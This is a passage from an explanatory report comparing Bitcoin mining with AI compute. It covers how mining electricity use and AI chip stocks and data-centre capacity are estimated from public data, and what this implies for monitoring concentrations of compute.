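# What the History of Cryptocurrency Mining Implies for Monitoring AI Compute Concentration

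## Cryptocurrency mining, AI compute and the meaning of concentration

Cryptocurrency mining is the competitive computing work that maintains the records of a digital currency such as Bitcoin and earns miners new coins. AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Both industries fill large buildings with chips and look for cheap power to run them, and a fairly small number of companies hold much of the capacity in each. Governments have tried for years to count, register, tax or ban mining, and have more recently turned their attention to AI chips. Compute governance means using computing hardware to observe, allocate or restrict AI development. Little published work compares the two industries directly, so most comparisons are inferences from separate literatures.

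### How proof of work turns electricity into coins

Without a safeguard, the owner of a digital coin could send the same coin to two people. A bank prevents this by keeping the ledger. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that founded the system, the pseudonymous Nakamoto proposed a ledger that any computer could help keep. Transactions are grouped into blocks, and each block carries a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can alter an old entry without redoing every block since.

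The network still needs a way to decide which block comes next. A vote by internet address would fail because one person can hold many addresses, so Nakamoto tied the right to add a block to computing work. A miner combines the contents of a proposed block with an arbitrary number and runs them through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a fixed-length output that nobody can predict. If the output falls below a target, the block is valid and the miner collects the reward. Otherwise, the miner changes the number and tries again. Finding a valid block takes an enormous number of attempts, but checking one takes a single hash. Under this system, called proof of work, a blockchain accepts a new block only with evidence that someone made a large number of trial computations.

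Cambridge (2025), an industry report from the university's Centre for Alternative Finance, likens the search for a block to a lottery in which hashes are the tickets. Hashrate is the number of hashes miners compute per second, usually measured in exahashes (10^18 hashes). At the end of 2024 it was near 800 exahashes per second, so finding a block took about 4.8 × 10^23 hashes on average. Each hash uses a little electricity, and in late 2026 the miner who finds a block receives 3.125 bitcoins plus small fees. A miner with 1% of the hashrate can expect to find about 1% of the roughly 144 blocks mined each day, earning about 4.5 bitcoins before fees.

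The size of the target sets the difficulty of the lottery. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software checks how long those blocks took and rescales the difficulty to bring the average back to ten minutes per block. If the hashrate doubled, blocks would arrive every five minutes until the next adjustment, which would then double the difficulty. Extra machines therefore bring no lasting increase in the supply of coins. The same coins are divided among more machines, so a miner has to grow as fast as everyone else to keep the same income. Difficulty also falls when miners switch off machines. It dropped about 20% between a peak in October 2025 and mid-June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

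This mechanism has a side effect that matters for monitoring, because anyone can run it backwards. A block takes on average 2^32 hashes (about 4.3 billion) for each unit of difficulty, and 600 seconds, so:

hashrate ≈ difficulty × 2^32 ÷ 600

The difficulty of 145.09 trillion that took effect on 27 November 2026 implies a network hash rate of about 1,039 exahashes per second, close to the seven-day average of 1,033 in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026). The industry's total computing power can therefore be estimated from public data, with some error because block discovery is random. Its make-up cannot be worked out from difficulty alone. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) points out that difficulty summarises block production over an interval and does not identify any company,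 outage or price move behind a change.

### From home computers to industrial sites

The first miners used the general-purpose processors in personal computers. Neumueller (2023) dates the later steps in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*. By October 2010 miners had started using graphics cards, which suit simple calculations done in parallel and were about six times as efficient. Reprogrammable chips followed in 2011. Manufacturers announced the first ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) in 2012 and delivered them in 2013. An ASIC is a chip built for one task, and a mining ASIC can only compute hashes.

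The network's hashrate grew more than four-hundredfold in 2013, according to the Cambridge figures. Home computers could no longer compete, and critics at the time correctly predicted that mining would move to professional data centres. Neumueller reports that the leading 2016 mining machine from Bitmain, a large manufacturer, made 11.5 trillion hashes per second, while its 2022 successor made 140 trillion. Supplying the hashrate of late November 2026 would take about 7.4 million of the 2022 machines.

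### What AI chips do, and why it takes so many

AI researchers began using graphics cards at about the same time as miners, and for the same reason. Training a neural network means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network performs well on its training data, and most of the work is multiplication that a chip can do in parallel. The data-centre chips developed from these cards, such as Nvidia's H100, are still programmable. Analysts measure AI compute in chips, operations per second, or H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given stock of chips in peak 8-bit operations per second.

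A rough calculation shows why frontier models, the most capable of their time, need so many chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It gives an H100 chip's peak speed as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and assumes that training achieves 30% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 2,100 years to train GPT-4, and 10,000 of them would need about 78 days. The compute used to train notable models had by then doubled roughly every six months since 2010, much faster than chips improved, so developers bought or rented more chips.

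The chips in a large training run also have to exchange partial results continually, so developers put them in one place and connect them with fast networks. Mining machines can work separately because each guess is independent of the others. Running a finished model is less demanding than training one. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, though a popular service needs thousands.

### Five things that can be concentrated

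A statement that computing power is "concentrated" can refer to at least five different things, and they need not go together.

| What is concentrated | In Bitcoin mining | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | A handful of companies sell nearly all ASICs | A few companies design the chips, and one, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates most of the advanced ones |
| Chip ownership | Mining companies and some individuals | Mostly hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon |
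| Operational control | Often a mining pool, which combines many miners' machines and decides what goes into their blocks | Whoever runs the data centre and can admit or cut off users |
| Use | Hashing only | Training or running models, or other work, for the owner or a tenant |
| Location | Sites with cheap power | Sites with large grid connections and cooling |

AI is where the owner and the user of computing hardware most often differ. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data centre industry, describes data centres as suppliers to customers who train models themselves or rent the capacity on to others. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) may own few of the chips it uses.

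In mining, the main fear concerns operational control, and the threshold is half the hashrate. Suppose an attacker controls a share *q* of the hashrate and honest miners control the rest, *p*. The attacker pays for something, then secretly builds a rival version of the ledger that omits the payment. Nakamoto showed that the attacker's chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is (*q*/*p*)^*z* if *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. A seller who wants the risk below 0.1% must wait for 5 further blocks against an attacker with 10% of the hashrate, 24 against one with 30%, and 340 against one with 45%. No wait is long enough against an attacker with a majority. Such an attacker can also censor transactions by refusing to build on blocks that contain them, but cannot create coins from nothing or spend other people's.

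Cambridge estimated that buying such a majority would take 1.74 million new machines, costing $11 billion, and 6.1 gigawatts of power to run them, but called this a simplified figure that understates the true cost. An outsider would need more machines than that, because they would have to match all of the hashrate already running, and 1.74 million machines would supply only about half of it. Controlling existing machines through pools is cheaper, and two pools together directed more than half of the hashrate in late 2024.

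AI has no equivalent of the 51% threshold, and different kinds of concentration raise different concerns. Concentrated manufacture and ownership raise concerns about market power, because a company that controls a scarce input can set its price or favour its own products. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, observed that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had entered partnerships with large American compute providers. Concentrated use raises concerns about dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user design a pathogen. Concentrated control and location raise concerns about political power, because whoever can switch off a large part of a country's computing has leverage over everyone who relies on it, and a government can most easily reach the sites on its own territory.

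Not all fears about AI compute concentration depend on market share. A developer with 2% of the world's AI compute could train a dangerous model if that were enough for the training run, and the compute held by others would not make the model any safer. Market share is a useful indicator of market power and political leverage, but the absolute amount of compute one user controls matters more for dangerous capability.

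### Measuring concentration

Three measures recur in both literatures. The top-*n* share is the combined share of the *n* largest participants. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all participants, so it gives extra weight to large ones and reaches 10,000 when one participant holds everything. The Nakamoto coefficient, which comes from the study of blockchains, is the smallest number of participants that together hold a majority.

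Take three firms, A, B and C:

| Shares of A, B and C | Top-2 share | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 35%, 20% | 80% | 2,025 + 1,225 + 400 = 3,650 | 2 |
| 55%, 25%, 20% | 80% | 3,025 + 625 + 400 = 4,050 | 1 |
| 45%, and 55% for B and C under one owner | 100% | 2,025 + 3,025 = 5,050 | 1 |

Between the first row and the second, A gains ten points from B. The top-2 share stays the same and the HHI rises by about a tenth. Only the Nakamoto coefficient shows that A can now act alone, which is the change that matters for a blockchain. AI has no special threshold at 50%, so the HHI or a top-*n* share is usually the more natural choice.

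The third row describes the same machines as the first, but all three measures are much higher because an investigator has discovered that B and C have the same owner. Any such measure is only as reliable as the decision about who counts as one participant, and that decision depends on the level at which concentration is measured. For example, a list of chip owners and a list of chip users would give different results for the same data centres.

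### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry and colleagues start from the importance of compute to frontier models and ask which AI inputs a government could actually govern. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and skilled people have rights that limit how closely anyone may track them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern.

AI compute is detectable because large-scale training uses thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, large by earlier standards, would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip busy with one customer's work is not available to another. It is quantifiable because regulators can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Its supply chain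 is also concentrated, with advanced fabrication relying on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments could use these properties to see who is building what, steer chips towards some projects, and enforce rules.

Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it hosts, and that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI. Several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy".

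Critics and proponents share three main worries. Monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, especially if cloud companies must report on what their customers do. It could also entrench incumbents, who can best afford compliance and influence the rules in their own favour, and it would give the state more power. Finally, monitoring may become less effective as better chips and algorithms lower the cost of any given capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that governments might then have to monitor more and more compute as dangerous activities require less of it. Sastry and colleagues argue, however, that the most capable models will still come from the few actors with the most chips, as long as larger training runs keep bringing improvements.

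Mining offers a test of the first three properties. Mining machines are also physical objects that draw a great deal of power, so governments ought to have been able to find them, cut them off and count them. Several tried, but owners had a financial incentive to avoid being found. The results are unusually easy to check because Bitcoin's hashrate is public, so observers can compare reported closures or registrations with changes in the worldwide total, whereas AI compute has no equivalent public measure. Mining is a weaker test of the fourth property, because that depends on each industry's own suppliers.

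Mining hardware is easier to hide than a frontier training cluster, because a miner can run one machine in a garage and still earn a proportionate return. But its purpose is easier to identify once an inspector finds it, because a mining ASIC can only hash. An inspector who finds ten thousand AI chips still has to learn who is using them and whether it is to train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or do something else.

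## How Bitcoin mining's electricity use is estimated

Nobody meters the total electricity that Bitcoin miners use. Miners work in many countries, buy power under private contracts and do not have to register with the network. But the hashrate is public, so researchers can estimate the total by multiplying the number of hashes by the energy each one probably takes. The best-known estimate is the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance launched in July 2019 and has revised several times since.

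### The basic calculation

Analysts express a mining machine's efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy it needs to make a trillion hashes, so a lower figure is better. A machine that draws 1,000 watts and makes 10 terahashes per second needs 100 J/TH. A mining site also needs power for cooling and other equipment. Analysts allow for this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power its computers draw. The network's power demand is then:

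power = hashrate × joules per terahash × PUE

One exahash per second at 1 J/TH takes one megawatt, before overhead.

Cambridge's figures for 30 June 2024 can be used to check the formula by working backwards from electricity use to hashrate. Cambridge surveyed 49 mining firms with nearly half of the world's hashrate. Weighted by size, the firms' machines averaged 28.2 J/TH, from which Cambridge estimated that the whole network used 138.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That is an average of 15.8 gigawatts, which at 28.2 J/TH would support 559 exahashes per second. This matches the industry report's hashrate of 558.7 almost exactly, but only with a PUE of 1, which leaves no power for cooling. With a PUE of 1.10, the same electricity would support only about 509 exahashes per second.

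Cambridge treats the agreement between the survey and the index as a reason for confidence in both. The index gave 137.4 TWh for the same date, less than 1% below the survey estimate. But the index used a more efficient average machine, at 25.3 J/TH, and added 10% for overhead, which the survey estimate did not. These two differences almost cancel out. With the same overhead, the survey estimate would be 152 TWh, about 11% above the index. That is still fairly close for two different methods, and the gap would be smaller if some firms had already included cooling in their answers.

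### How the index chooses the machines

The first input to the index is the daily hashrate. Miners find about 144 blocks a day, so chance alone typically moves a one-day estimate by about 8%. The index averages over seven days, which reduces this to about 3%. It originally showed a new power estimate every 30 seconds. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Change Log* records a switch to 24-hour intervals in May 2021, because the real-time hashrate was unreliable.

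The second input is a list of more than 100 models of mining machine that have come out since 2013. Manufacturers often advertise best-case performance, so the Centre adjusted their specifications with help from experts. To decide which of these models miners might still be running, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* uses a rule that Marc Bevand, an early analyst of mining's energy use, first developed. Miners run a machine only if the coins it earns at least cover its electricity. The least efficient machine that passes has an efficiency of:

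threshold = revenue per terahash ÷ electricity price per joule

The Centre assumes that electricity costs miners $0.05 per kilowatt-hour on average, in every year.

At the end of 2024, for example, Bitcoin's price was $93,390 and the hashrate was 796 exahashes per second. Miners earned about 450 new bitcoins a day, worth $42 million, for about 6.9 × 10^13 terahashes, or 61 cents per million terahashes before fees. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, 61 cents buys about 44 million joules, so a machine had to use 44 joules per terahash (J/TH) or less to cover its power bill. At ten cents, the threshold would have been 22 J/TH, below the network average of 23.7 J/TH given by the index.

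The five-cent assumption has been reasonably accurate as an average. Firms in the Cambridge survey reported a median electricity price of 4.5 cents in 2024. But individual miners can be far from the average. One firm's machines used 71.4 J/TH and, at the end of 2024, would have broken even only if electricity cost about three cents.

Miners also do not switch off a machine on the first day it is unprofitable, so the Centre averages the profitability threshold over 14 days. If no machine is profitable, it uses the last set of profitable machines.

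The index then produces three estimates. The last column of this table applies the formula to the hashrate at the end of 2024, with 12 J/TH for the best machines then available:

| Estimate | Assumed machines | PUE | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Every miner runs the most efficient model, at about 12 J/TH | 1.01 | About 85 TWh |
| Best guess | Miners run a mix of profitable models, averaging 23.7 J/TH | 1.10 | About 182 TWh |
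| Upper bound | Every miner runs the least efficient profitable model, at up to 44 J/TH | 1.20 | Up to 368 TWh |

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's published best guess for that date was 183 TWh. It describes both bounds as purely hypothetical. Manufacturers could not supply enough of the newest machines for everyone, and a miner with limited space would not fill it with the least efficient ones. Every row of the table uses the same hashrate, but the choice of machine changes the estimate almost fourfold, while the choice of PUE changes it by less than a fifth.

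### Why the index counted too many old machines

The best guess depends on how the Centre weights the profitable models. Originally, the Centre assumed that each one supplied an equal share of the hashrate, because nobody had reliable sales figures for the whole industry. This worked reasonably well when mining was not very profitable, since only fairly new models were profitable to run. But when the price of bitcoin soared, old models became profitable again and re-entered the calculation with the same share as the newest one.

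Giving old and new machines equal shares of the hashrate also means assuming there are far more of the old ones. It takes about twelve of Bitmain's leading 2016 machines to match the hashrate of one of its 2022 successors. Neumueller's review of the method found that, for December 2017, most of the machines in the model belonged to two Bitmain series from 2013 and 2014.

The problem was most serious in 2021. Between October 2020 and February 2021, the average efficiency of the machines in the model worsened from about 50 J/TH to almost 80, as if miners had reinstalled old equipment on a huge scale. They probably did reinstall some, because old machines were profitable again. But after China banned mining later in 2021, data centres elsewhere had so little space that even new machines sat in warehouses. Neumueller reasoned that operators were very unlikely to have given space to old machines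 while better ones were waiting.

In August 2023 the Centre began to weight each model of mining machine by age. A model has a weight of 1 in its first year, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the following years, and is excluded after five years. The first year starts two months after the model's release, to allow for delivery and installation. The Centre based these weights on the accounts of listed mining companies, which commonly write off their machines over five years.

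Suppose only two models are profitable, a new one at 30 J/TH and a four-year-old one at 90 J/TH. Equal weights give an average of 60 J/TH. The new weights, 1 for the new model and 0.2 for the older one, give an average of (30 × 1 + 90 × 0.2) ÷ 1.2, or 40 J/TH, which lowers the electricity estimate by a third.

The actual correction was smaller, lowering the 2021 estimate from 104.0 to 89.0 TWh and the 2022 estimate from 105.3 to 95.5 TWh. Estimates for earlier years hardly changed, because machines had improved so quickly that most old ones were unprofitable anyway. The 2021 reduction came almost entirely from the revised machine mix. Average energy use per terahash fell 14%, from 74.2 to 63.6 J/TH, and the electricity estimate fell by the same proportion.

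### Evidence about the machines in use

The new weights are still an assumption, so Neumueller looked for outside evidence that recent machines had driven the growth in hashrate. One source was US import records, which gave the weight of mining equipment entering the country between March 2022 and March 2023. Neumueller used the specifications of four recent machines from the manufacturer Canaan to convert that weight into hashrate, which came to 55.76 exahashes per second. Dividing this by the US share of world mining, about 38% in the latest data, gave 147.35 exahashes per second of new machines worldwide. The network's hashrate rose by 130.76 exahashes per second over the same period, from 200.79 to 331.55.

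The import-based figure was about 13% too high, which is good for such a rough method. The true error may be smaller, because the import records count all new machines, while the rise in hashrate is what remains after miners retire old ones. Some of the machines imported in the last few months were probably not running by March 2023. The result also depends heavily on the US share, and a share of 43% instead of 38% would have produced an almost perfect match. The check makes it plausible that new machines accounted for most of the growth, but it cannot show whether a four-year-old model should have a weight of 0.2 or 0.4.

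Canaan's sales records provide a more direct check on the weights. Machines less than three years old made up about 77% of the hashrate that Canaan sold between 2017 and 2021. The revised model gave machines of that age about 76% of the network's hashrate at the end of 2021, while the old model gave them only 59%. The fit was worse for machines under a year old, which made up 45% of the hashrate Canaan sold but 21% of the network's hashrate in the revised model. Neumueller chose not to shift the weights further towards new machines, because Canaan had less than a fifth of the market and the machines it sold may not all have been running.

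The blockchain offers some evidence of which machines miners are using. Every block records the winning miner's nonce, an arbitrary number, and some models of machine search through the possible nonces in distinctive patterns. Coin Metrics, a data company, used traces of these patterns in the recorded nonces to estimate how much of the hashrate came from two older Bitmain models, the S7 and S9. The Centre added these estimates to the index in July 2021 but removed them in May 2022 because they seemed increasingly to overstate how many of the old machines were still running. It went back to weighting every model equally, which turned out to have a similar bias, and took another fifteen months to correct that.

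The idea may have been better than that episode suggests. Coin Metrics continued its work and in June 2023 published an estimate of 117.4 TWh for the network, close to the 118 TWh that Cambridge's later growth figures imply for the same month. But the patterns can change as miners install new machine models or software, and an outside user cannot tell from the blocks alone when an old interpretation has stopped working.

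### Starting from miners' income

Alex de Vries, a researcher who runs the website Digiconomist, objects to guessing the machine mix at all. De Vries argues that estimates from machine specifications come out too low, because they leave out cooling, hot climates and unreliable equipment. Digiconomist's *Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index* starts from money instead. The more miners earn, the more machines they can afford to run, so:

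electricity = miners' income × share spent on electricity ÷ electricity price

In April 2024, Bitcoin miners were earning $23.1 billion a year. De Vries assumed that they spent 36.28% of this on electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives 167.55 TWh a year.

This method needs no list of machines, but the share spent on electricity is just as hard to observe. An earlier version of the index fixed this share at 60%. In *Serious faults in Digiconomist's Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*, Bevand (writing as mrb) called that figure unrepresentative of current machines and calculated that the index was too high by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. Bevand had devised the rival approach and so was not neutral, but the share clearly affects the estimate. At 60%, the April 2024 estimate would have been 277 TWh.

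With the lower share, the two indices were close, as Cambridge's best guess had peaked at 180 TWh in March 2024, slightly above de Vries's figure for April. They can still diverge quickly when miners' income changes, because Bitcoin's price can double in months, faster than miners can install machines. Income can also fall faster than miners retire equipment. In April 2024 a scheduled rule change halved the number of new coins in each block, but Cambridge's best guess at the end of June was only about a quarter below its March peak.

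### The forecast of two degrees of warming

Estimating future electricity use means predicting how many people will mine and with what machines, and the most famous attempt went badly wrong. In *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2018), Camilo Mora and colleagues argued that Bitcoin could cause this much warming within three decades if people adopted it as they had adopted other common technologies. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, Mora's employer, gave a date as early as 2033 in *Bitcoin can push global warming above 2°C in a couple decades* (2018).

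Energy researchers then rebuilt the calculation, and *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2019) reported five main faults in the original. The forecast started from an estimate for 2017, in which Mora's team assigned each block mined that year a machine chosen at random from a list, with every model equally likely. This implied 114 TWh of electricity. Many of the listed machines no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their electricity, and when Masanet and colleagues removed them, the same calculation gave 28 TWh. They also objected that equal weighting gave too much influence to slow, inefficient models. The Cambridge index excluded unprofitable machines from the start but did not fully correct the weighting problem until 2023.

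Mora's team then divided the 2017 emissions by the number of transactions, which gave 665 kilograms of carbon dioxide per transaction, and multiplied this by the number of transactions they expected in future. But finding an almost empty block takes as many hashes as finding a full one, so extra transactions do not in themselves use more electricity. De Vries's figure of 1,018 kilowatt-hours per transaction is a fair average for a given moment, but it also does not measure how much electricity the next transaction will add.

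The projected growth in transactions was also implausible. In the fast scenario, annual transactions rose from 104 million in 2017 to 78 billion in 2019, but Digiconomist, a critic of Bitcoin, estimates that the blockchain can carry at most around 220 million a year. The forecast also held the efficiency of mining machines constant for a century. According to Cambridge, the hashrate rose by 455% between January 2021 and December 2024, while electricity use rose by only 111%.

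Mora's team published a reply to the critique by Masanet and colleagues in 2019. *Could Bitcoin emissions push global warming above 2 °C?* (Dittmar and Praktiknjo, 2019) also addressed the claim. The near-term projections have since proved far too high. Even the slow scenario had 8 billion transactions by 2023, which at 665 kilograms of carbon dioxide each would mean about 5.3 billion tonnes a year. Cambridge's survey-based estimate for mid-2024 was 39.8 million tonnes, less than a hundredth of that.

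Others made forecasts like Mora's. The International Energy Agency recalled in *Bitcoin energy use* that prominent news articles had said Bitcoin was on course to use all of the world's energy by 2020.

### The latest total and its uncertainty

The newest estimate comes from a conference talk in which Neumueller previewed the second Cambridge industry report, then due later in 2026. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026), a trade-press account of the talk, the network was using about 190 TWh a year in December 2025, up 38% from June 2024. The figure is preliminary and comes from a survey of firms with slightly more than half of the world's hashrate. Most of the increase may have come early in the period, since the index had already reached 183 TWh by the end of 2024. However, the survey and the index are not strictly comparable.

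National estimates are less certain than the worldwide estimate because mining difficulty can't be broken down by country. The US Department of Energy estimated that cryptocurrency mining used about 50 TWh in the United States in 2024, or 1.2% of the country's electricity. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, calls US usage uncertain because miners have had no general duty to report it.

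Estimates of global electricity use have come closer together over time. The 2018 estimates on the Centre's list range from 22 to 105 TWh, while those published between August 2021 and February 2022 range from 89 to 117 TWh. They do not all cover the same dates, so part of the spread is real change in electricity use. But researchers could calculate the hashrate to within a few per cent throughout, and most of their disagreement came from their assumptions about the machines and how miners would behave.

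The same uncertainty is a bigger problem when estimating computing from power. At the end of 2024, an observer who knew only that Bitcoin mining drew 20.9 gigawatts could not have estimated the hashrate precisely. With a PUE of 1.10 and machines using between 12 and 44 J/TH, it could have been anywhere from 430 to 1,580 exahashes per second. Difficulty data showed that it was 796. Someone who estimates AI compute from a data centre's power supply has no such public figure to check the estimate against.

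## How AI computing capacity is estimated from outside

No public ledger reports how much AI compute exists. The large technology companies publish, at most, total electricity figures for their data centres. Google researchers once put machine learning at 10–15% of the company's energy use, but Google no longer separates AI from other work and has called the distinction "not meaningful", according to *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025). Outsiders therefore either count the chips that manufacturers sell, or find data centres and estimate how many chips each can hold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, does both and publishes its data.

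### Counting chips from sales

The simplest way to estimate how many chips a company has sold is to divide its revenue from them by their average price. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue every quarter but does not consistently break it down by model. Epoch AI splits the revenue among models using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, then takes prices from press reports and analysts. For 2024, it assumed that Hopper-generation chips, mainly the H100 and H200, sold for $25,000 to $32,000 each. At those prices, $10 billion of Hopper revenue would correspond to about 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

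Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later disclosed figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwells outside China, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure amounts to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low. The Hopper comparison is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted some of its prices in light of Huang's figures.

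There is less evidence for other makers. Google designs its own chips (TPUs) and buys them from Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and divides it by the estimated production cost per chip plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on one company disclosure, and for Huawei on outside analysts' figures. In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

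These counts passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total covers chips delivered, including some that may not be running yet. Nvidia records a sale when hardware reaches its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months after that. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, though it expects them to make little difference while sales grow so quickly. The data also do not show which country a chip is in. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the main figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

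### Counting chips from packaging capacity

De Vries-Gao, who created the income-based Bitcoin index as Alex de Vries, instead started from manufacturing capacity. Most advanced AI chips go through a packaging process called CoWoS, in which TSMC joins a processor to fast memory on a shared piece of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Packaging is therefore a much better basis for counting AI chips than chip fabrication in general. TSMC could not meet demand for CoWoS in 2023 or 2024, so its CoWoS capacity was a reasonable guide to how many chips it packaged.

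Analysts estimated that TSMC could process 126,500 packaging wafers (discs of silicon) in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024, and how many of them each customer used. De Vries-Gao multiplied each customer's wafers by the number of chips that fit on one:

| Chips | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 |
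| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3.34 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 |
| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 |

Some of these inputs are guesses. De Vries-Gao assumed that Nvidia split its 2023 wafers equally between two generations, and halved an analyst estimate of 14 Blackwell chips per wafer because TSMC was struggling to make them. But the Hopper total of 4.1 million by the end of 2024, including versions for China, is plausible. Analysts put sales of one Chinese version, the H20, at about a million that year, which leaves roughly 3 million for the rest of the world. Nvidia kept selling Hoppers through most of 2025, so that estimate is consistent with Huang's figure of 4 million by October.

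To get from chips to electricity, de Vries-Gao multiplied each chip's rated power by the number made, which gave 3.8 gigawatts. The other parts of a server add 79%, making 6.8 gigawatts. If the hardware runs at 65% of its rated power on average and the building has a PUE of 1.2, the demand is 5.3 gigawatts. This covers only Nvidia and AMD, which used 57% of TSMC's packaging capacity over the two years. If the other customers' chips use the same amount of power per unit of packaging capacity, the total is 9.4 gigawatts.

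De Vries-Gao's published range for hardware made in 2023 and 2024 is therefore 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts, or 46 to 82 terawatt-hours a year. The lower figure covers only part of AI hardware, because it leaves out chips made for Google and other customers. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025. De Vries-Gao projected from this that AI systems could draw 23 gigawatts by the end of that year, more than Bitcoin mining.

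Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, which is fairly close to de Vries-Gao's 23 gigawatts. But Epoch AI started from less chip power and used a larger multiplier. It multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data centre, which implies 12 gigawatts of chips. De Vries-Gao's steps multiply rated power by only 1.4, which implies more than 16 gigawatts of chips. Part of the difference in multipliers is reasonable, because de Vries-Gao allowed for hardware that is idle some of the time. With the same multiplier of 1.4, however, Epoch AI's chips would draw only about 17 gigawatts. The Cambridge survey and index of mining agreed in a similar way, because one difference cancelled another.

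### Finding the buildings

Sales counts do not show where the chips went, so Epoch AI looks for data centres, starting with news, company announcements, social media and databases. An approximate location is often enough to find a site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. They found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for one of Meta's.

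A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the ground outside, where satellites can photograph it. Free images with a resolution of ten metres are enough to date when land was cleared and roofs were completed, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

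Permits provide details that the images do not show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so US companies normally need an air-quality permit for them, and the application gives the number of generators and their power. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, but they increasingly install much less at the largest AI data centres, so an analyst who assumed full backup would underestimate the site's power capacity.

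Permits and announcements describe what a company plans or wants others to believe, and images can be used to check them against what was built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for two sites. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permission for only 15.

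### From fans to chips

Once the analysts have identified the cooling equipment, they estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI based this step on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using features such as the number and diameter of the fans. The power available to the computers is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also produce. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI estimates the power of the whole site by multiplying IT power by a peak PUE (the ratio of total site power to IT power at full capacity) of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others.

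The first step can work well, as it did for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The number of chips follows from IT power:

chip quantity = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

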